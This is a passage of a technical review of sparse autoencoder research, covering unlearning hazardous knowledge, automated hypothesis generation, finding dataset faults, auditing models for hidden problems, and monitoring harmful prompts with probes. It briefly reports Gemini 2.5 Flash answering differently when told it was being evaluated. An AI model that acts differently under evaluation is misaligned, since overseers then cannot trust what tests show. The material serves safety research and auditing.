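The goal of unlearning is to remove a body of knowledge from a model without harming the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this with SAE latents in two small Gemma chat models (*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, 2024). They looked for latents that were often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely on general ones, and measured the result with multiple-choice questions.

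Setting the latents to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to give them large negative values whenever they would have been active, which pushes the activation the opposite way. This lowered the models' scores on the hazardous questions, but it damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did. RMU is an existing method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. The SAE method seemed to do less harm than RMU on a second measure of side effects, how well the model predicted ordinary text.

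In a control experiment, Farrell and colleagues tested whether the dictionary directions mattered. They kept the encoder as a trigger but pushed activations along the direction of a randomly chosen latent. Unlearning became much weaker on Gemma 2 2B but worked just as well on the older Gemma 2B, where the SAE may have served only to detect when to disrupt the model.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a modified form of clamping preserves harmless knowledge better than both the original method and RMU. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered another model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, where guessing would give about 25%, while its general knowledge score fell by less than one point. The model and subject differ from those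 in the 2024 study, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The method redirects activations using one collection of texts to forget and another to retain. Like clamping, it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without it.

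## Finding patterns that nobody has labelled

Detection, steering and unlearning all start from a concept that someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results on SAEs share this starting point. If researchers can name a concept, they can label examples of it or ask for it in a prompt, and simple methods work well in both cases. Finding out what makes people click on a headline is harder. A linear probe can learn to predict clicks, but its weights don't reveal what the successful headlines have in common. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, from which researchers can pick the ones that predict clicks.

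"Unknown" here means only that the researchers could not have specified the answer beforehand. For example, they may not know that headlines about surprise get more clicks, even though surprise is a familiar concept.

Peng and colleagues also argue that faulty latents do less harm in discovery. A latent that misses half the relevant texts is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the right concept. People or a language model can then check the texts for that concept directly, without the latent, and this check will also expose a bad suggestion.

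The paper acknowledges that some researchers consider known concepts more important. Nanda, who co-wrote the harmful-intent study, partly agrees with the paper's argument. In his exchange with Marks, he said that most good applications of SAEs were in hypothesis generation and discovery, and that he leaned towards making these the field's central focus.

### Headlines, reviews and speeches

The main evidence comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, whose five authors also wrote the position paper. Their method, HypotheSAEs, takes a collection of texts with a known outcome, such as clicks, and has three steps:

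1. Turn each text into an embedding, a single vector that summarises its content, and train a small SAE with roughly 1,000 latents on these vectors.
2. Predict the outcome from the latents using a regression with an L1 penalty, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents keep a weight.
3. Show a language model texts that activate each of these latents strongly and weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Do this three times and keep the description that best separates 200 sample texts.

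Each description is a hypothesis about the outcome. To test the hypotheses, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which held-out texts fitted each description, then put all 20 descriptions into one regression. They counted a hypothesis as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20).

They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. BERTopic groups the embeddings into topics. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20 for each dataset, and the cost of analysing the speeches.

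| Method | Headlines (clicks) | Restaurant reviews (rating) | US congressional speeches (party) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, while the best other method produced 24. NLParam and HypoGeniC used at most 20,000 training texts because of their cost, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. But HypotheSAEs had its largest lead on headlines, where all the methods could use the full set of 8,800 training examples, so extra data can't fully explain its better results.

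The SAE's lead in predictive performance was smaller. All 20 of its hypotheses together had an AUROC of 0.69 on headlines (against 0.66 for the next-best method) and 0.70 on speeches (against 0.68). On reviews, HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variance (0.78 against 0.76). But its most predictive hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating, while the SAE hypotheses mentioned food poisoning and rude staff.

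Some of the findings also went beyond an earlier study of the speeches, which had listed 300 phrases that mark a speaker as Republican or Democrat. Counting these phrases predicted party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised the AUROC to 0.74. The phrase list includes "oil companies" as a sign of a Democrat, while the matching SAE hypothesis specifies criticism of oil companies.

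The method depends on accurate descriptions, and Movva and colleagues prove how accurate they need to be. Let $S_{\text{latent}}$ be the difference in average outcome between texts that activate a latent and texts that do not, and $S_{\text{desc}}$ the same difference for texts that do and do not fit its description, both taken as positive. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1,

$$\left|S_{\text{desc}} - S_{\text{latent}}\right| \;\le\; \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(q_{\text{latent}},\ q_{\text{desc}})} ,$$

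where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent's activity, and each $q$ is the share of texts without the latent or the described concept. Suppose a latent has a difference of 0.13, the median size among the significant headline hypotheses, and that both the latent and the concept occur in 5% of headlines. The formula then guarantees that the description predicts clicks only if its precision and recall are both above about 0.88. Many descriptions of latents are less accurate than that, so the test on held-out texts is essential.

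HypotheSAEs uses embeddings of texts, so its success doesn't show that an SAE can reveal what happens inside a particular model. As evidence that SAEs can do this, Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, which used a close relative of SAEs. After a language model had written the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line, which ended with that word. Experiments that intervened on the model supported the conclusion that it plans its rhymes. This is a good example of discovery, but Peng and colleagues do not compare it with what another method would have found.

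### Language models as a rival

Language models can also both propose and test hypotheses. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ExperiGen that does this. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis, another tests it by running statistical code, and the first uses the result to refine its proposal. The paper reports that ExperiGen found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, including HypotheSAEs.

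They also had GPT-4o make predictions using each method's hypotheses. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The first five tasks use test data from a different source, period or domain than the training data.

| Task | ExperiGen | HypoGeniC | HypotheSAEs | GPT-4o without hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 85.2 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.4 |
| Headline engagement | 66.5 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.9 |
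| Mental stress | 80.8 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 68.2 |
| AI-written text | 85.0 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| Persuasive arguments | 91.2 | 89.0 | 84.0 | 81.9 |
| Congressional speeches | 79.4 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 73.7 |

On three of the six tasks, GPT-4o did better without any hypotheses than with those from HypotheSAEs. This may be partly because five of the six datasets have fewer than 1,000 examples each, which is very little for training an SAE from scratch. With 40,000 training speeches, HypotheSAEs moved slightly ahead of HypoGeniC, though not of ExperiGen. In both this comparison and the one by Movva and colleagues, the researchers' own method did best, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than either.

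A more serious problem is that a statistically significant hypothesis can still be spurious. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs found that "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker. Sengupta and colleagues showed that the majority party uses the phrase more, whichever party that is, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The effect disappeared when they controlled for the session, and reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority. Testing on held-out speeches from the same sessions could not have exposed the error.

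*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) offers a partial remedy. The second step of HypotheSAEs works with any statistical model, so researchers can include other variables, such as the majority party, when they select the latents. This helps only if they already suspect the right variable. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines SAE hypotheses with formal tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. These tests protect against chance findings, but a real pattern in a biased dataset will still pass.

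### Faults in datasets

Sometimes an unwanted pattern is what researchers are looking for. Smith and colleagues found the question-mark latent in the harmful-intent study by inspecting the latents that differed most between their harmful and harmless prompts. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. After finding this and other differences, such as closing brackets, they gave both sets of prompts the same formatting.

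The cleaning probably helped the linear probe too, in which case SAEs contributed to its near-perfect score. Smith and colleagues also point out that the SAE need not be trained on the model being monitored. Because the faults are in the data, a team could use a small model with published SAEs to check a dataset before training probes on a larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in the labels of CoLA, a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. One latent, with an AUROC of 0.76, seemed to respond to bad grammar. It also activated on sentences labelled grammatical, many of which looked ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. When CoLA was new, a similar check with native speakers found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language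 models.

On the sentences with contradicted labels, the latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was much more accurate than logistic regression. This comparison overstates the latent's advantage, because a classifier that reproduced CoLA's labels perfectly would get all of these sentences wrong, while random guessing would get about half right. Across all the test sentences, the latent was only about as accurate as the original labels. Since both give yes-or-no answers, about half of the latent's disagreements with the labels would be false alarms, and a person would still have to check each disagreement.

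The punctuation latent that best separated human from AI-written texts had an AUROC of 0.82. It led the researchers to look at how the texts ended, and they found that AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space.

Simpler methods could have found both faults. The sentences that were labelled grammatical but that logistic regression classed as ungrammatical also included many real errors. For the AI-text dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and found that it gave its highest scores mostly to punctuation. Marks thinks this second method arguably counts as interpretability too, so in his view it reduces the credit due to SAEs but not to the field.

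SAEs keep two advantages, according to Kantamneni and colleagues. Websites such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions and example texts for many latents. In theory, latents can also separate several causes at once, while a probe's highest-scoring texts reveal only the dominant one. If a probe gives a closing bracket a weight of 3 and a question mark a weight of 1, nearly all of its highest-scoring texts will contain brackets. Researchers could fix the bracket problem, retrain the probe and then discover the question marks, but the latents would show both cues from the start.

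### Comparing and auditing models

The same approach can reveal how models differ. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran every text through Llama 3.3 70B, regardless of which model had written it, and recorded each latent's highest activation across the text's tokens. To compare two models, they measured the share of each model's answers that activated a given latent and subtracted one share from the other. A language model summarised the largest differences as hypotheses, and another checked those hypotheses against every answer. Two of the researchers, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, also worked on the harmful-intent study.

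In answers to 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4, a model from xAI, invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than nine other models and clarified ambiguous questions 20 points more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more formal, academic definitions in coding tasks when its instructions said it was being evaluated. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues had a language model read pairs of answers and propose differences directly. The differences it found were smaller on average than the SAE's and cost two to eight times as much to find. This comparison leaves out the cost of training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done.

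The researchers also looked for pairs of concepts that occur together unexpectedly, which can reveal biases in training data. For latents $i$ and $j$, active on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the texts and together on a share $p_{ij}$, they computed

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\ln\!\big(p_{ij} / (p_i\,p_j)\big)}{-\ln p_{ij}} ,$$

which is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. They kept pairs with a high value and dissimilar descriptions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and all of these contain emojis, as do 30 others. The NPMI is then $\ln 25 / \ln 100 \approx 0.70$, above the cut-off of 0.6 that the researchers used on real data.

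Jiang and colleagues hid 10 texts with planted correlations among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the correlations, while a language model that read all the texts found them only when the texts were in certain orders. But an SAE with 65,536 latents has about 2 billion candidate pairs, and two latents that are active only on the same single text have a normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of 1, the maximum. They expect users to read through the top pairs and decide which ones matter.

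About 4,000 of this SAE's latents have no description, possibly because Goodfire had removed many of the harmful ones. A safety audit using the rest could miss the patterns the team cares about most. The method also analyzes only the text a model writes, so it can't find a goal or belief that never affects that text.

Auditors can test their tools on a model that someone has deliberately trained to have a hidden problem. Marks reports that semantic search was a good baseline in one such auditing game, which he worked on. Semantic search finds texts by meaning instead of exact wording, and needs no access to the model's activations. He took the result mainly as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. Another participant in the same discussion thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't use a model's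 internals, but expected that methods without that access might not always be enough.

Marks also disputes how much discovery matters, estimating that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability lies in finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people can name a concept but have no data that isolate it. For example, a model's answers may reflect its own beliefs or its estimate of the user's beliefs. If the two agree on every question people can check, no labels can separate them. SHIFT, which removed a classifier's reliance on gender without gender labels, dealt with a mild version of this problem. A commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

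### Detecting first, explaining afterwards

Rahman recommends flagging harmful prompts with a linear probe and using an SAE only to explain them. When the probe's score for a prompt passes the cut-off, the SAE's encoder computes that prompt's latents, and a reviewer sees descriptions of the most relevant ones. The SAE does not affect which prompts the system flags, so its weaknesses as a detector cannot cause a missed attack.

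The most active latents are not necessarily the ones that raised the score. Using the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$, where $d_i$ is the dictionary direction of latent $i$, one can split the probe's score exactly:

$$w \cdot x + b \;=\; \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;+\; (b + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}) .$$

Each term in the sum is one latent's contribution. Even a very active latent contributes nothing if its direction is perpendicular to $w$. In the made-up example of harmful prompts and closing brackets, the linear probe wrongly flagged a harmless prompt with the activation $(0, 2)$. The danger latent contributes 0 to that score and the bracket latent contributes 2, so the reviewer can see that the closing bracket caused a false alarm.

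The term $w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ is the part of the score that comes from the reconstruction error, which no latent explains. It may be largest on unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues found that reconstructions lost the most information about harmful intent. A reviewer should see its size alongside the latent descriptions, because latents that account for only a third of the score explain it poorly, even if their descriptions sound sensible.

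The split is exact, but a latent's description may still be wrong. Researchers can test the description by editing the prompt. If a closing bracket caused the alarm, deleting it should lower the score by about the bracket latent's contribution, and other edits of the same size should change the score much less. Researchers can also label many flagged prompts for the described concept without using the latent, a check that Peng and colleagues recommend for discoveries. If the supposed cause is no more common among the false alarms than among other harmless prompts, the explanation is probably wrong.

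An accurate explanation can also be useless to the reviewer. Rahman found a safety-related latent among the ten most active for 98% of harmful prompts, but its usefulness to a reviewer depends on how often one also appears in false alarms. Suppose a probe flags 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. If 90% of the false alarms also have such a latent, seeing one raises the chance that a flagged prompt is harmful from 90% to only 91%. If 20% do, the chance rises to 98%.

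The most direct test would be to give reviewers flagged prompts whose correct classification is already known. All reviewers would see the prompt and the probe's score. One group would see nothing else, a second would also see the SAE's explanation, and a third would also see an explanation from a language model that had read the prompt. The SAE would be worth using if the second group made fewer mistakes than both other groups, or worked faster than both without making more mistakes.
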